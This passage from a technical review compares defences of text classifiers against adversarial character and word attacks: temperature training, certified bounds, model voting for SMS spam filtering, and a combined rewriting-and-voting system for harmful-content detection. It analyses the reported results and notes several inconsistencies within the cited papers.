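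TTSO++ looks much better, but most of its gain comes from the fixed temperature. With two labels, entropy can't exceed about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small adjustment probably doesn't explain the three-point lead over TTSO. The gain also varies by task. On SciTail, an inference dataset, TTSO++ raised accuracy under TextFooler by about 10 points rather than 41.

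A more serious doubt is whether the defence makes the model more robust or only makes damaging alterations harder to find. Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which label comes first, but it does change the confidence figures that TextFooler uses to rank words. A defence that alters confidence could therefore make the search fail even though damaging alterations still exist. Wang and Lin cite earlier work on this "illusion of robustness" and argue that temperature training counteracts it, but their main experiments use the attacks' default settings and so don't rule it out. A tester could check for it by rescaling the scores to ordinary confidence levels and running the search again.

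This doubt bears directly on Zéroe, because any protection that comes from misleading a search would disappear against its random attacks.

Bouri and Saoud take a different approach and penalise the model for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. Their method computes a matrix $\mathcal{M}$ that limits how far each output $F_i$ can move:

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

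If the limit is smaller than the predicted label's lead, no synonym swap within the allowed set can change the label, whichever attack finds it. This guarantee gave a reported 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB film reviews. It doesn't cover swaps outside the set, and it was derived for older networks and a state-space model called S4, not for BERT.

### Voting among different models

An alteration that breaks one model's tokens may leave another's intact. Salman and colleagues combined BERT with two simpler classifiers, fastText and an LSTM, and flagged a message if any of the three called it spam. They also tried replacing the ordinary BERT with the one they had trained on inserted letters and invisible characters. That model had not been trained on any of the three attacks in the table.

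| Filter | Spaces | Reordering | Homoglyphs | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-attack BERT alone | 96.4% | 94.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Ordinary trio, any vote | 96.7% | 93.1% | 83.4% | 2.86% |
| Trio with two-attack BERT, any vote | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.6% | 2.94% |
| Trio with two-attack BERT, majority | 83.2% | 73.7% | 48.6% | – |
| Seven public models, any vote | 94.9% | 77.6% | 83.4% | 13.90% |

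Against homoglyphs, the ordinary trio did better than the two-attack BERT without training on any attack, and using both defences did better still. (The paper's text also gives 91.42% for that last result, but its table has 88.6%.)

The LSTM seems to explain most of the advantage. Alone, it caught about 72% of spam with homoglyphs, compared with 41% for the ordinary BERT and 33% for fastText. It also caught about 72% under the invisible-character and reordering attacks. Perhaps the rate barely changes because the LSTM can't recognise the altered words in any of the three cases and tends to classify unreadable text as spam. If so, it would also flag legitimate messages with unusual characters.

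The extra false positives are a drawback even for the trio. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages are spam. At the published rates, the trio with the two-attack BERT would catch nearly all 50 but also flag about 28 legitimate messages. The BERT trained on all nine attacks would flag about eight legitimate messages, and it caught 99.5% of homoglyph spam. If an attack is already known, training on it is the better choice.

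Adding more models can greatly increase false positives. In the ensemble of seven public models, one model alone wrongly flags 13.0% of legitimate messages, which accounts for nearly all of the ensemble's 13.9%. Salman and colleagues also report 11.36% for an ensemble of seven models they trained themselves. That figure can't be right if all the rates were measured on the same messages, because the seven individual rates add up to only 6.4%, and an ensemble that flags a message when any model does can't exceed that sum.

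One recommendation is to use majority or unanimous voting for bank messages and one-time passwords, where a false positive does the most harm. But majority voting caught less than half of the homoglyph spam, so a defender who adopts it loses the protection that voting was meant to provide.

### A system that combines several defences

The harmful-content study argues that adversarial training mostly protects against attacks seen in training. Its own system, ARHOCD, combines rewriting, voting and adversarial training:

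1. LLaMA writes several new versions of the input text with the same meaning.
2. Five detectors score the original and every rewrite.
3. A small network weights the scores, starting from a rule that gives less weight to texts and detectors whose scores vary a lot.
4. The system compares the weighted average with a threshold.

Training alternates between the detectors and the weighting network, using clean and attacked texts. With $N$ rewrites, each input requires $5(N+1)$ detector predictions, in addition to running the language model.

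The case for rewriting rests on a formula. For one detector and a simple average, the chance of a correct label is at least

$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\delta$ is now the distance between their mean and the threshold. More rewrites raise this minimum, provided the mean is on the correct side. The formula also treats the scores as uncorrelated, which is optimistic for rewrites of one text. With nine rewrites and a correlation of 0.5 between scores, averaging reduces the variance by 45%, not 90%. The prompt also mentions misspellings, synonyms and rephrasing, so the rewriting isn't entirely blind to the kinds of attack in the test.

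The researchers trained the system on a mix of DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted and TREPAT, then tested it on ExplainDrive. This is one round of a leave-one-out test. They also tested the system with parts removed, which directly checks the criticism of adversarial training.

| Version | Attack success, known attacks | Attack success, ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.59% | 13.16% |
| Without adversarial training | 13.64% | 16.80% |
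| BERT alone instead of five detectors | 14.88% | 30.67% |

In this test, adversarial training cut the success rate of both the known attacks and the unseen one by about 22%. Voting had a larger effect, especially against the unseen attack.

Comparisons with other methods support the criticism a little more. The researchers gave every rival method five detectors and a way of generating and combining several versions of a text. ExplainDrive then succeeded 16.29% of the time against models trained on the three attacks and 17.54% against models trained on random synonym swaps, so the mix of attacks added little once the other defences were in place. Embedding-space training did much worse, at 26.42%. The paper also gives 16.29% for another method, so one entry may be a copying error, but two other methods that train on attacks had similar rates of 15.11% and 15.38%.

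ExplainDrive is also a fairly easy unseen attack to defend against. It makes several kinds of alteration, and the training mix already covered changes to characters, words and sentences. The researchers appear to have tested every method on the same set of altered tweets, so the attack could not search for weaknesses in the full system.

### Choosing a defence

None of these defences was tested on Zéroe, so their results can't be ranked against Eger and Benz's leave-one-out gains. TTSO++ gained 41 points on film reviews and leave-one-out training gained about 10 on natural language inference, but the attacks and tasks differed. The SMS and harmful-content studies do compare training on several attacks with other defences against the same unseen attack, and in both the combination did best.

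That favours using both. Removing lookalike and invisible characters is a good first step because it takes little computation and doesn't depend on the model. Training on all the known attacks comes next. Voting and rewriting make sense where the defender can tolerate the false positives or the computation. TTSO++ takes little enough computation to be worth trying if its gain holds when the scores are rescaled.

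Leave-one-out testing can check how well the mix combines with another defence by running four versions against each held-out attack: one with no defence, one with only the mix, one with only the other defence, and one with both. The table shows where the evidence is strongest.

| Defence | Unseen attacks with evidence of protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of attacks | New character attacks, especially in inference | Heavily joined words; inserted sentences |
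| Character table | Listed lookalikes and invisible characters, by design rather than by test | Unlisted characters; typos; synonyms |
| Correction by a language model | Character edits, synonyms and rephrasing in tweets | An attacker who searches against the corrector |
| Character-level model | Random character changes | Missing words; homoglyphs |
| Embedding-space training | Small gains against some word and character edits | Long training for little protection |
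| TTSO++ | TextFooler and TextBugger at default settings | Possibly random attacks and rescaled scores |
| Any-vote ensemble | Homoglyphs, reordering and, slightly, inserted spaces | False positives |
| Rewriting, voting and training together | ExplainDrive, after training on three other attacks | Computation; no search against the full system |
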